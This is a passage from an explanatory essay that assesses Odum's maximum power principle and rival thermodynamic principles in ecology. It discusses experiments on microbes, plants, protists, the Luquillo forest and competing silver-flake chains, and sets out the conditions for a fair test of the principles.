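| One shared pool of 100 units | 18 | 9 |
| Two separate drops of 50 units | 11 | 26 |

In the shared pool, the fast strain eats about 85 of the 100 units before the thrifty strain has time to multiply. In separate drops, the fast strain can eat only its own 50.

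Bachmann and colleagues used *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that makes lactic acid. The normal strain gets two molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose when sugar is plentiful. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* explains that a mutant that cannot make lactic acid in the usual way gets three but grows more slowly. The normal strain wins in an ordinary stirred culture, but Bachmann and colleagues saw the slow mutant take over in the drops. When they let several strains evolve in drops, mutations that altered glucose transport into the cell raised the yield. The evolved strains appeared to lie along a frontier on which higher yield came with slower growth.

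This is good evidence for the dilemma, because the same bacteria evolved in different directions depending on whether they shared their food. *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* (Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment that complicates this evidence. The researchers expected the drops to favour *E. coli* cells that excreted less acetate, a partly used food. After 53 rounds they examined 90 isolates and found no shift toward full respiration. The strain they studied in detail excreted as much acetate per unit of glucose as its ancestor. Its cells were 11% smaller but 23% more numerous, and total biomass had risen by roughly 10%.

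Unlike *L. lactis*, *E. coli* can feed on its own waste, acetate, once the glucose runs out. *E. coli* cells also shrink during this slower phase of growth, so the same amount of food produces more cells. Selection in separate drops favours strains that leave more viable descendants, and a strain can do that without using energy more efficiently. The evolved strain also grew 39% faster on glucose, partly because a mutation had repaired a defect in its ancestor. A trade-off between growth rate and yield restricts only organisms that are already close to their limits, so a gain in yield need not always slow growth.

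Waste can also feed other species. *Clonal Reinforcement Drives Evolution of a Simple Microbial Community* describes an *E. coli* population that began as one clone on a single limiting resource and evolved into a stable community of three strains. The strain best at capturing scarce glucose favoured fermentation over respiration, and the other two lived on what it excreted. In the invented chemostat, the fast strain fails to turn about 24 units of sugar an hour into biomass. If 12 of those units emerged as edible waste and a second strain turned half of them into biomass, total output would rise from 6 units an hour to 12. That would still be less than the 15 the thrifty strain produced alone, but the loss would be much smaller.

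### Roots as weapons

Plants can waste resources competing with each other. A root that takes up water and nutrients also keeps them from neighbouring plants. Game theory therefore predicts that a plant with competitors will grow more root than it would need by itself.

Suppose two plants share a pot with enough nutrients for 100 units of growth. Each plant gets nutrients in proportion to its share of the roots, and each unit of root uses up one unit of growth.

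| Roots of A | Roots of B | Growth left for A | Growth left for B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 25 | 10 | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

If plant B has 10 units of root, plant A gains by growing 25. When B also grows 25, neither plant can gain by changing its root size alone, but each has less left for leaves and seeds than when both had small roots.

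In *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground*, Padilla, Mommer and colleagues (2013) found such behaviour in two meadow plants. When each grew alone, the grass *Festuca rubra* had denser roots than ribwort plantain (*Plantago lanceolata*) and drew nitrate in the rich soil layer down to a lower level, so by the R* rule it should have won. When the two grew together in containers for two growing seasons, the plantain made 252% more root than expected from its growth when alone, and the grass made 72% less.

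The plantain's response began within four weeks, while nitrate was still plentiful, and was just as strong in poor soil as in rich. Padilla and colleagues inferred that a competitor's presence, rather than a nutrient shortage, had triggered it. The plantain also did more than displace the grass, which would have made its gains roughly match the grass's losses. In some soils, it grew more root mass with half the number of plants than it had when it filled the whole container.

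This counts against a simple use of R* over short periods, since how a plant behaves when grown alone may not predict how it behaves beside a rival. It is weaker evidence against the theory's long-run predictions, because two seasons in 11 containers cannot show what would happen after a decade, and some of the losing species in Dybzinski and Tilman's study took a long time to disappear.

The experiment also does not show that the mixture had less useful power. Roots are part of a plant's growth, so the extra roots would count as useful if useful power were measured by net photosynthesis, even if they only took nutrients from a neighbour, but not if it were measured by the number of seeds. Supporters of the maximum power principle therefore have to decide whether growth that only cancels out a rival's growth is useful to the whole system.

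### When the parts and the whole agree

Supporters of Odum can reply that feedback corrects these losses. But feedback does so only if enough of the benefit returns to the organism that produced it, and the same condition applies to Odum's reinforced pathways.

*How public can public goods be?* analyses a model with one resource, in which some cells do work that releases food for all. These producers outcompete non-producers exactly when the share of the benefit they keep exceeds what they lose by producing. If they lose 5% on the same scale, producers that keep 10% outcompete non-producers, but those that keep 1% do not, even though the food they release may be worth far more than 5% to the population.

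A cell that releases food outside itself often captures only a small share of it. Yeast cells release an enzyme that splits table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell, and *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* reports that in a continuously mixed culture only about 1% of these simpler sugars enter the cell that made them, while the rest drift away. In its model of cells on a network, cooperation does better when the food spreads slowly and takes a long time to break down, and when the colony is more like a line or a sheet than a solid mass. According to Bachmann and colleagues' 2016 review, both the growth rate and the yield of the population can fall if cheats, which use the food without helping to produce it, take over.

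Recycling depends on location in a similar way. Crombach and Hogeweg (2009), in *Evolution of resource cycling in ecosystems and individuals*, built a computer model in which one individual's waste is another's food. Resource cycles formed and evolved to be as short as possible. Crombach and Hogeweg varied the strength of indirect selection for recycling by changing the spatial setting, and this changed how the community divided up the work.

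Selection among groups can also favour the whole. The cells in each oil drop form a group, and these groups suit this kind of selection unusually well. Each group starts from one cell, so nearly all its members are identical. It grows to no more than about 100 cells, which gives a cheating mutant little chance to arise and spread. There are millions of drops, and the productive ones seed more of the next generation.

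Group selection can work even when the groups are not clones. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* describes an experiment with two strains of *L. lactis* that fed each other. One split milk sugar and released glucose, and the other broke down milk protein into pieces that both could use. A third strain, the cheat, used their products and contributed nothing. Growing the strains repeatedly in drops and mixing them between rounds increased the share of the two cooperators. The cheat could thrive only in a drop with cooperators, while cooperators did well when they landed together without it.

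Few ecosystems resemble those drops. A forest grows from too many parents, and it does not produce new forests in proportion to its productivity. Many animals and plants do start from a single cell, and Pfeiffer and colleagues suggested that the high yield of respiration may have helped the first simple multicellular organisms evolve from single cells. The cells of one tree share almost all their genes and reproduce only through the tree's seeds and pollen, so a cell that saves sugar for the others helps copies of its own genes. Neighbouring trees have no such common interest, and one can gain by shading another even if the forest then grows less wood.

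## Whether the principle can be tested

A forest that grows less wood than it could because its trees shade one another seems to be evidence against the maximum power principle. But a supporter can reply that competition between trees is a constraint, and that the forest grows as much wood as competing trees can. If such a reply is always available, no observation of a forest could refute the principle.

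### The objection

Suppose the plants in an old meadow put 12 units of energy a day into new leaves and seeds, and an ecologist calculates that they could put in 20. A supporter of the principle can attribute the missing 8 units to a constraint that the ecologist left out, such as a shortage of phosphorus. If phosphorus turns out to be plentiful, the supporter can suggest another constraint, because Lotka's clause about constraints does not list them.

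The supporter can also dispute the figure of 12 by suggesting that the plants may spend the other 8 units on making poisons. The meadow has survived, so the poisons presumably helped, and by that reasoning its useful power was 20. If supporters can add constraints or widen the meaning of "useful" after seeing the result, no observation counts against the principle. The claim that people maximize utility faces a similar objection, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

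An appeal to a constraint can still be legitimate. If the meadow is short of phosphorus, adding phosphorus should raise its output. If the output stays at 12, that explanation was wrong. A supporter could then suggest that the meadow is short of nitrogen, which would take another experiment to test, but after several failures there is little reason left to believe that 12 was the maximum.

Hall and McWhirter quote Hall's recollection that Odum never really tested the principle and sometimes said that, like natural selection, it was extremely difficult or even impossible to test directly.

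Comparing the maximum power principle to natural selection only partly helps to defend it. Biologists test hypotheses about how selection acts on specific traits. They might predict that long-legged wolves will survive a hard winter better, measure the wolves' legs beforehand and count the survivors afterwards. If the short-legged wolves do better, that hypothesis fails, but the theory of natural selection doesn't, because it doesn't predict which trait will be favoured. The maximum power principle does make such a prediction, namely that selection favours systems with the greatest useful energy flow. If ecologists treat the principle as a framework that no single result can refute, it gives them no reason to expect high power in the next forest they study.

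Chapman and colleagues compare the principle with conservation of mass instead. They describe maximum power as a tendency, not a law, but suggest that an ecological theory at odds with it is likely to be wrong "over sufficiently long time scales". Conservation of mass applies over any period, so one sealed jar that gained weight would be a serious problem for it. A single low-power ecosystem would not be the same kind of problem for maximum power, because "sufficiently long" doesn't specify when that ecosystem should have disappeared. Researchers can test a tendency, but they need many cases and a stated period.

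### Too many kinds of energy

Odum's approach needs a single quantity that adds up all the available work in an ecosystem. In 1993, critics of his thermodynamic conjectures concluded that nobody had a workable definition of this total, because organisms hold energy in so many forms and use it in so many ways.

The energy available to an animal or fungus depends on its digestive chemistry as well as on its food, and a total in joules does not show this. A kilogram of dry wood releases about as much heat when it burns as a kilogram of dry leaves, but a deer can digest the leaves and hardly any of the wood, while a wood-rotting fungus can live on the wood.

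The critics also argued that data and models at many scales contradict the standard derivations of the principle, and that it therefore fails as a general principle of ecological evolution. This is consistent with the complaint that nothing could count against the principle, because the two criticisms apply to different versions of it. Measurements can disprove specific predictions, such as that forests maximize net photosynthesis or that animals run at 50% efficiency. If Odum's supporters leave open which quantity is maximized and under what constraints, they avoid that risk but predict very little. It would be unfair for them to cite evidence for the specific version and then defend only the open one.

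### Emergy and empower

In the early 1970s, Odum began to rank different kinds of energy by how much low-grade energy it takes to make each one. This led to emergy, spelled with an "m" for memory, which is the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, that went directly or indirectly into making a product. Transformity is the emergy per joule of product, and empower is the flow of emergy per unit of time. Odum then restated his principle to say that, among competing networks, those that maximize empower will prevail.

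Suppose 1,000,000 joules of sunlight produce 10,000 joules of grass, which produce 1,000 joules of rabbit. The grass and the rabbits each have an emergy of 1,000,000 solar emjoules (joules of sunlight used up in producing them). The transformity is 100 for the grass and 1,000 for the rabbits, so a joule of rabbit counts ten times as much as a joule of grass.

Suppose the rabbits become less efficient, and the same grass produces only 500 joules of rabbit. Their transformity doubles to 2,000, but their emergy is still 1,000,000. Calculated in this way, empower measures how much sunlight went into the rabbits, regardless of how much they wasted. It is closer to Lotka's energy flux than to the useful power described in 1955. Odum could answer that wasteful rabbits return less to the pasture, which then captures less sunlight, but that is an additional claim about how pastures work.

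Hall and McWhirter report the objection that it is unclear how far back in time to count emergy. The emergy of coal might include the sunlight that fell on ancient swamps, and perhaps also the energy that buried and compressed the plants. Branching flows are another problem. Lahlou and Truffet (2019), in *Self-organization and the Maximum Empower Principle in the Framework of max-plus Algebra*, set out the usual rules. If a farmer divides wool with an emergy of 1,000 into two batches, 60% and 40%, the batches get 600 and 400. If a flock with an emergy of 1,000 yields both wool and meat, each gets the full 1,000, because producing either one took the whole flock. Adding them together would count the same emergy twice, so when both later enter the same process, the rules count only the larger figure. Lahlou and Truffet note that ordinary linear algebra can't handle this properly and can produce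 negative transformities, which would mean that a product took a negative amount of sunlight to make.

Defenders reply that many of these criticisms also apply to other methods, such as life cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of making and using a product. This is a fair defence of emergy as an accounting method, because an analyst can choose a cut-off date, apply it to two products and learn something from the comparison. But Odum's principle requires natural selection to favour empower, and organisms respond to the energy they receive, regardless of how it was produced. Two identical bags of sugar can have very different emergies if one factory used far more fuel than the other, yet bacteria will grow equally well on both.

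Lahlou and Truffet also offer a proof of the maximum empower principle. They assume that the network is in a steady state, that no emergy appears from nowhere, and that emergy returning through feedback counts only once. Under these assumptions and their accounting axioms, calculating empower is equivalent to finding the best combination from a set of possible ones. They point out that the result doesn't depend on the exact definition of available energy. That is a strength in a theorem about accounting, but it also suggests that we can learn little about forests from it. Testing whether forests with low empower lose to those with more requires comparing forests.

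### Rival principles

Empower is one of several candidates for the quantity that ecosystems are supposed to maximize or minimize. *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* lists others, including maximum entropy production and these two:

- Minimum specific dissipation, which goes back to Prigogine and Wiame in 1946, concerns the energy that a system turns to heat per unit of its mass.
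- Maximum exergy, which Jørgensen and Mejer proposed in 1979, concerns the available energy stored in the system.

Like the maximum power principle, each of these holds that real ecosystems have the highest or lowest value of some quantity among the states open to them.

The two hypothetical strains of bacteria from the chemostat show how the candidates conflict. The table gives hourly figures for each strain growing alone. It expresses biomass as energy and counts any sugar energy that does not end up in biomass as dissipated.

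| Strain | Sugar consumed | Biomass produced | Energy dissipated | Biomass in the vessel | Dissipated per unit of biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 29.94 | 14.97 | 14.97 | 49.9 | 0.30 |
| Fast | 29.96 | 5.99 | 23.97 | 20.0 | 1.20 |

The fast strain takes over. Dissipation rises by 60%, as maximum entropy production predicts, and energy flux rises very slightly, as Lotka's principle predicts. But the useful power of the culture and the energy stored in it both fall by 60%, and specific dissipation quadruples. If the efficient strain had won, as it did when each cell had its own drop of broth, the predictions that succeeded here would have failed, and vice versa. An ecologist who chooses a principle after the experiment can therefore claim success whichever strain wins.

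Maximum power and maximum entropy production also predict different operating rates for a single system. *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production* argues that most systems that live by dissipating energy work faster than the rate that gives maximum power. The 10-volt battery delivers the most useful power with a 1-ohm load. With a 0.25-ohm load, the battery uses 80 watts instead of 50, but the load receives only 16 watts instead of 25. An organism that regularly ran faster than its power peak, as the battery does with the 0.25-ohm load, would be evidence for maximum entropy production over maximum power. However, the same paper says that systems maximize entropy production only "to a degree consistent with that system's survival", so an organism that slowed down to its power peak could be explained by saying that survival required it.

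### Explaining or relabelling

Some ecologists think the conflict is mostly not real. Fath, Patten and Choi compared several of these quantities in 2001 and concluded, according to Hall and McWhirter, that they are all consistent with one another within a network analysis.

A growing forest can move toward maximum entropy production and minimum specific dissipation (dissipation per unit of biomass) at the same time. Suppose its biomass rises from 100 units to 400 while its total dissipation rises from 50 to 100. Total dissipation has doubled, but specific dissipation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. If biomass then stops growing, any further rise in total dissipation also raises specific dissipation, so the forest can move toward one extreme only by moving away from the other. *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* says that the two principles cannot both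 hold for a given system.

Chapman and colleagues instead apply maximum power to young ecosystems and maximum entropy production to mature ones. A young ecosystem has little biomass and uses much of its energy to grow, so it maximizes the rate at which biomass accumulates. Eventually energy or, more often, nutrients run short. In a mature ecosystem, production roughly equals respiration, and all incoming energy leaves as heat through maintenance and through animals eating and being eaten.

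Part of this is true by definition. If a forest's biomass is steady, it must dissipate as much energy as it takes in, whether that is 5 units or 10. Showing that production equals respiration therefore doesn't show that dissipation is at a maximum. Chapman and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the mature system consumes as much energy as its resources allow. This would explain something if ecologists could use it to predict how much energy a forest on a given soil will consume, or when it will change from one stage to the other. If they call a forest mature only when its growth has stopped, saying that it now follows a different principle just restates that it has stopped growing.

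The choice of scale creates a similar problem. Chapman and colleagues cite work on river networks, in which the channels minimize drag while the whole network drains the energy of falling water as fast as possible. The two descriptions are compatible, but researchers have to say beforehand which level should show the minimum and which the maximum. There is not much reason for confidence on this point, since Garth Paltridge originally presented his 1975 model of the atmosphere, now the standard early example of maximum entropy production, as a case of minimum entropy production.

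### Entropy production as the driver of selection

Some recent papers treat entropy production as the cause of natural selection. Wang (2025), in *The Driving Force of Natural Selection*, a preprint of an article that appeared in *Biological Theory* in 2026, starts with a closed box in which a partition with one large hole and one small hole separates two coloured gases. When both holes open, more gas mixes through the large one. Wang concludes that systems follow the combination of pathways that raises entropy fastest, a rule that some physicists call the fourth law of thermodynamics. Wang then argues that mutations give organisms different rates of entropy production, and that natural selection favours the fastest combination. Wang acknowledges that the argument fails if the fourth law is wrong.

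The box example shows only that more gas passes through a large open hole than through a small one. It does not show that a third, closed hole would open because opening it would speed up the mixing. Living things have to evolve new ways of using energy, which is more like opening the third hole.

Wang also imagines two species that produce entropy at the same rate per individual and have the same surplus energy. One spends the surplus only on its own survival, while the other spends part of it on extra offspring. The second species becomes more numerous and so produces more entropy in total. But natural selection already explains the greater numbers, and the extra entropy is a consequence of them. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which the type that leaves more offspring lowers total entropy production, like the grazers that cropped the grass so short that they had less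 to eat. Wang's principle predicts that such a type will lose, whereas Darwin's theory predicts that it will win.

A fire releases the energy in a forest faster than animals and microbes do. Wang answers that fire cannot sustain this rate from season to season, whereas living things can. That is reasonable, but it changes the principle from the fastest rate to the fastest sustainable rate, and Wang does not say how long a rate must last to count as sustainable.

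De Gioia (2026), in *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?*, takes a more careful approach by working out when selection would have this effect in a model chemostat. Entropy production from metabolism at equilibrium is

Δ*S* × (*J* − κ*C*),

where *J* is the rate at which nutrient enters, κ*C* is the rate at which unused nutrient flows out, and Δ*S* is the entropy produced per gram consumed. Selection for faster uptake lowers *C*, so entropy production rises toward a ceiling of Δ*S* × *J*. The rise is steady if the nutrient level adjusts much faster than the strains evolve, and it is quicker when uptake rates vary more. Trade-offs lower the ceiling.

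This makes the claim testable, because an experimenter can check the conditions before measuring the result. But every strain in the model has the same Δ*S* and gets the same biomass from a gram of nutrient. Strains succeed in the model because they take up nutrient faster, which raises entropy production, so the model does not support the idea that entropy production drives selection. De Gioia also notes that maximum entropy production still has no universally accepted derivation.

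Supporters see the principle's breadth as an advantage. *Beyond the Second Law* argues that explanations based on entropy production avoid the dispute over whether selection acts on genes, individuals or groups. They do, but a test still has to measure the entropy production of a particular system. Annila and Baverstock (2026), in *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, extend the second law to technology, economies and societies as well as living things, but concede that the paths of evolution remain "profoundly unpredictable". Biologists can observe only those paths, even if the theory is right about the final state.

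### Comparing a system with its alternatives

To say that a system is at a maximum, we need to know what other states it could have been in. Santiago Doyle and colleagues proposed a general way to identify those states in *A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems*. They noted that most earlier papers were theoretical and only a few tested predictions.

1. Build a mathematical model of the system from experimental data, detailed enough to calculate its energy flux and dissipation.
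2. State the constraints. Each one rules out some combinations of the model's parameters, and the remaining combinations are the alternatives open to the system.
3. Draw many of these alternatives at random and calculate the quantity of interest for each. This gives the spread of values to expect if nothing is being optimized.
4. See where the real system falls within that spread.

If a real population dissipates more energy than 990 of 1,000 random alternatives, chance is a poor explanation, but exceeding only 600 of them is no sign of a maximum.

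The true limit on a constraint, such as how much food a population could obtain, is often unknown. In such cases, Doyle and colleagues compare the population only with alternatives that match its observed energy flux. A population that is the best of all the alternatives must also be the best of this smaller group, so failing the restricted test counts against optimization. Passing it is weaker evidence, because a population with a different flux might do better.

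Doyle and colleagues illustrated the method with a model of a mammal weighing about 100 grams. It has ten age classes and a maximum lifespan of 1.3 years, and females mature in the fifth class, at about 70% of full size. The first constraint is that the population neither grows nor shrinks. In a simpler species that breeds only once, the chance of surviving to breed multiplied by the number of daughters must then equal 1, as with a 50% chance and 2 daughters or a 10% chance and 10 daughters. The second constraint fixes the total energy flux. They then drew survival and birth rates at random and calculated the dissipation of each population that met both constraints.

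The resulting distribution has a steep lower edge, with many alternatives close to the minimum, and a long upper tail. Even a modest measurement error near the minimum could therefore make an ordinary population look optimal or hide a real optimum. Populations with similar survival rates also had similar dissipation, which suggests that a field study should measure survival especially accurately.

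The example stops before the fourth step. Doyle and colleagues took typical mammal values from the literature and did not compare the spread with a real population, so the example is not evidence for or against any of the principles. Because they fixed the energy flux, the example could show only whether a population dissipates an unusually large or small share of that flux, not whether selection raises it.

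One weakness of the method is that its random draws depend on the scale used. Suppose yearly survival can be anything from 50% to 90%, which corresponds to average lifespans from 2 to 10 years if lifespan is 1/(1 − survival). If we draw survival rates evenly, half of the alternatives have survival below 70%. If we draw lifespans evenly, only a sixth do. The same animal could look ordinary on one scale and unusual on the other, so the choice of scale needs a biological reason.

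Doyle and colleagues stress that the constraints are also part of the hypothesis. If a test fails, the population may not be optimizing anything, or the ecologists may have chosen the wrong constraints. Doyle and colleagues recommend starting with the few constraints needed to make the model realistic and adding more if no optimum appears. This is a sensible way to look for ideas, but ecologists who keep adding constraints until one population looks optimal repeat the mistake of the meadow's defender. They would need to test the new constraints on a different population.

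Finally, a population that passed would be unusual, but we wouldn't know why. Selection for early breeding might produce high dissipation as a side effect. Researchers would have to vary dissipation or power experimentally and see whether success changes as a result.

### Conditions for a fair test

For a fair test, researchers have to choose in advance how to measure useful energy flow, such as net photosynthesis per square metre for a meadow. If they want to count energy spent on poisons or deep roots as useful, they should say so before they know which meadow lasts.

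The choice of system boundary matters as much. The fast bacteria won, which supports the principle if power is measured per gram of organism but contradicts it if power is measured for the whole culture. Researchers who measure entropy production also have to decide whether to include sunlight that turns to heat as soon as it lands, since bare, lifeless soil converts it very well. De Gioia's model avoids this problem by counting only the entropy produced by metabolism.

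A test also needs a specified time span. *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) holds that selection favours the history with the most dissipation, not necessarily the most dissipation at each instant, so a system may dissipate less for a while if this leads to an innovation that raises the total. This could be true, but it would allow any low reading today to be explained away unless someone specifies when dissipation should rise. For grassland, "averaged over 20 years, including at least two droughts" would be specific enough.

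The last requirement is a list of the other states open to the system and the other theories that predict the outcome. Testing Odum and Pinkerton's original claim requires a measured curve of power against efficiency, since otherwise nobody knows where the peak is. Yet among the studies they reviewed that cited the 1955 paper, Chapman and colleagues found none that explicitly treated power output as a function of efficiency. A test is also more informative when the theories predict different outcomes. If one grass has both higher net photosynthesis and a lower R* than its rival, its success fits the power principle and Tilman's theory equally well. In a better experiment, researchers would grow a grass that has more power alongside one that can survive on less nitrate, and record both predictions before sowing.

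## What experiments, field studies and history show

Few studies come close to meeting these conditions. Chapman and colleagues started from 520 papers that cited Lotka's first 1922 paper or Odum and Pinkerton's, and found only 11 ecological studies that tested the maximum power principle or a close relative of it. Seven of the 11 are modelling studies. Three use stored available energy instead of power, and three use empower.

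That leaves five studies that address maximum power by name. Two are models, one of water moving through a catchment and one of how fish choose water temperatures. A third is a review of Odum's 1957 study of Silver Springs in Florida. Only two are experiments in which living things compete or develop. None of the six studies that cite the 1955 paper plots power against efficiency.

Chapman and colleagues think their count is probably too low, because Odum's early work did not always say what it was testing. They assume that he meant Silver Springs as a test. But an energy budget for one spring can't show that the spring uses more energy than its competitors did, because it includes no competitors. Maximum entropy production has been the subject of more ecological studies, 22, but most of those are models too.

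### Protists in competition

The best direct evidence comes from protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*. DeLong (2008), in *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments*, reanalysed three sets of published experiments. When two species share a culture, either species can exclude the other, or both can persist. In all ten cases, the result was the possible outcome with the highest power. The power of each species grown alone was enough to predict the winner.

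All ten predictions were correct, which guessing would achieve only about once in 1,000 attempts if each case had two equally likely outcomes. The result is less impressive if the same species appear in several of the experiments, because the cases are then not independent. As in Dybzinski and Tilman's work on prairie plants, the predictions used measurements taken outside the competition. But the experiments were already finished, so nobody had to commit to a prediction before seeing the result.

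The meaning of the result depends on how experimenters calculate a culture's power. They usually count cells, so they also need an estimate of how much energy each cell uses. If they assume that every gram of protist uses energy at the same rate, the culture with the most biomass has the most power, and the test shows only that the more abundant species wins.

The choice of measure can change which of the two hypothetical strains of bacteria in the chemostat ranks first. The thrifty strain, which lost, would rank first by biomass or by new biomass produced per hour, while the fast strain would rank first by heat given off.

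Resource competition theory may predict the same winners as the maximum power principle. Under its R* rule, the species that leaves less food uneaten when grown alone wins. Suppose a culture receives 100 units of food a day and uneaten food washes out. If one species leaves 10 units and another leaves 15, the first eats 90 and the second eats 85. The species that leaves less food therefore always eats more. If power means energy intake, no experiment with a fixed food supply can distinguish between the two theories.

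The two predictions do differ when the food regrows. In the hypothetical pasture, the winning grazer ended up eating less than the one it excluded had eaten. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, report that simple models support the R* rule where the two conflict. Protists would suit a direct comparison, because they can eat living bacteria that multiply in the same flask. An experimenter could pair a species that takes in more energy when alone with one that survives on fewer bacteria.

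DeLong's result therefore gives the maximum power principle limited support. It shows that power can predict which species wins in a simple culture, but not that power is a better predictor than the amount of food a species needs to survive.

### Microcosms that control their own light

Cai, Montague and Davis (2006), in *The maximum power principle*, studied whole communities in small aquatic ecosystems where the acidity of the water controlled how long the lights stayed on. Photosynthesis removes carbon dioxide from water and makes it less acidic, while respiration does the opposite. A community could therefore change the amount of light it received by changing the balance between the two.

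This is an ingenious way to study Odum's reinforced pathways because the community's activity affects its energy supply. An experimenter can therefore see whether a community that can get extra energy develops in a way that captures it. In an ordinary aquarium, the algae can absorb more or less of the light but can't make the lamp shine for longer.

A longer light period in this design would not by itself show selection, because the algae already present might adjust their chemistry within hours and change the light period before any species had become more common. To detect selection, an experimenter has to track which species or strains increase and check whether they are the ones that lengthen the light period. A good comparison would be a second microcosm that receives exactly the same hours of light as the first but whose algae cannot affect the lamp. If the same species took over in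 both, their effect on the lamp could not be the reason.

Second, the problem of shared benefits arises again, because all the algae in a microcosm share its light. A strain that lengthens the day also lengthens it for its neighbours, so it gains an advantage only if it uses the extra light better than they do. The microcosms themselves do not compete or leave offspring, so they can show how a community responds to feedback from its energy supply, but not that communities with more power displace those with less.

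### A peak on a mountainside

The best-known field study comes from the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico. Hall and McWhirter report that Nancy Harris, Charles Hall and Ariel Lugo measured the photosynthesis and respiration of columns of forest at different elevations. The team had predicted that useful power, measured as net photosynthesis, would be highest partway up the mountain, and they found the maximum at about 800 metres.

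Temperature and cloud cover explain the pattern. Trees near sea level photosynthesize the most, but they also respire the most because it is hot. Trees near the top respire less, but clouds block much of the light. The invented figures below show how this produces a peak.

| Position | Total photosynthesis | Respiration | Net photosynthesis | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near sea level | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
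| Middle elevation | 85 | 45 | 40 | 47% |
| Near the top | 50 | 22 | 28 | 56% |

As in Odum and Pinkerton's curve, useful power is highest at an intermediate efficiency. Hall, who took part in the study, and McWhirter say the finding is evidence that the maximum power principle guides the evolution of forests. Hall also suggests that forest production may peak at intermediate latitudes for similar reasons.

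But such a peak could arise without selection. If cuttings from a single tree were planted at all three elevations, they would have no genetic differences for selection to act on. They would still respire more in the heat and photosynthesize less under the clouds, and their net photosynthesis could well be highest at the middle elevation because the climate there suits the tree best.

According to the principle, the forest at each elevation has as much useful power as its local constraints allow. That could be true even if useful power fell steadily from the bottom of the mountain to the top, so the principle also doesn't predict a peak along the slope. And the forest at 800 metres could have the highest net photosynthesis on the mountain but still fall far short of what other trees could achieve there.

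A better test would compare different trees at the same elevation. Researchers could plant seedlings from the bottom, middle and top of the mountain together at each of the three sites. If selection has raised net photosynthesis, the local trees should usually do better at their own site than trees from elsewhere. This would compare variants that selection could have acted on, but it would not show that the whole forest maximizes power, because trees that do well individually may shade one another.

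Rivers raise a related problem. Odum had to explain why meandering streams, which Leopold and Langbein studied, release energy more slowly than straight ones would. Yet Hall and McWhirter list the same research among the evidence for the principle, arguing that indirect routes allow streams to collect and dissipate more available energy. But a kilogram of water that descends 100 metres gives up about 980 joules by any route, so a stream carrying a thousand kilograms per second over that drop dissipates about 980 kilowatts. Doubling the channel's length halves the power dissipated along each metre but leaves the total the same. The total can increase only if the network gathers more water or gathers it from higher ground, and we can't determine whether it does from the shape of the meanders.

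### Silver flakes that compete for a voltage

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) studied competition between nonliving systems in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They connected pairs of small vials to a single voltage source. Each vial held silver flakes suspended in alcohol and two needle electrodes 6 millimetres apart. When the voltage is high enough, the flakes line up into chains, and a chain that bridges the gap carries current. A resistor between the source and the vials limited the total current.

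In 14 of 15 runs, only one vial ended up carrying a significant current. The exception was the run at the highest voltage, 300 volts, in which the two vials carried 54% and 44% of the theoretical maximum. In a run at 130 volts, the vial with the larger current lost its lead when its chain broke and a chain formed in the other vial.

Usually only one vial forms a chain because the two are connected in parallel and so always have the same voltage across them. As soon as a chain forms in one vial, its resistance falls sharply and the voltage across both vials drops. The electric field in the other vial is then too weak to line up its flakes unless the first chain breaks.

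Han and colleagues think this reveals a general mechanism of selection, in which the structure that dissipates energy fastest removes the energy difference that its rivals need. The mechanism is real and works like a tall tree shading a seedling. But the flakes do not meet Lewontin's conditions. A chain leaves no offspring, and the next run starts with freshly mixed flakes. The team also prepared the vials in the same way. Chance differences in the flakes' positions, rather than any lasting difference between the vials, determined which chain formed first, so the only basis for calling the winner "more efficient" is that it won.

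The experiment is more useful for comparing maximum power with maximum entropy production. The resistor acts like the internal resistance of the battery in the earlier example, and the silver chain acts like the load. As the chain thickens, its resistance falls. The table uses one vial, an 80-volt source and a 500-kilohm resistor, which are typical settings from the experiment. The chain resistances are illustrative.

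| Resistance of the chain (kilohms) | Current (% of maximum) | Power in the chain (milliwatts) | Total power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 50 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 98 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

Power in the chain peaks when its resistance matches the resistor's. If the chain's resistance keeps falling after that, its own power falls while the total keeps rising. Han and colleagues found that the flakes usually went well past the peak. In 21 runs with a single vial, the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum, and in the paired runs it averaged 97.6%. The resistor then produced most of the heat, and the chain very little.

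This seems to support maximum entropy production over maximum power, but that depends on what counts as useful power for a chain of silver flakes. Heat inside the chain does not help it persist, and too much can break the contacts between flakes. According to Han and colleagues, the current holds the chain together, because charge builds up on either side of a break and pulls the flakes back into line. The flakes overshoot the maximum if we measure usefulness by the power dissipated in the chain, but move toward it if we measure usefulness by the current that repairs the chain. Odum and Pinkerton's definition of useful power is hard to apply to something that does no work and produces no offspring.

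Han and colleagues also tried silver nanowires, which are much thinner than the flakes. In the nanowire run they describe in most detail, the bundle's resistance fell until it roughly matched the resistor's and then stayed there, so the power in the bundle remained near its peak. Someone who had used only nanowires might have reported support for maximum power. The flakes conduct better on average, so their resistance fell further. Where the resistance stopped falling probably depended on the material, which makes the choice between the two principles look less fundamental.

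The high totals are also less impressive than they seem. In this circuit, any good conductor will bring the total close to the maximum, because the resistor then provides nearly all the resistance. A piece of copper wire between the needles would give a higher total than the flakes did. The average for single vials also covers only runs in which a chain formed. At low voltages no chain formed, and some nanowire samples settled to the bottom of the vial before they could connect.

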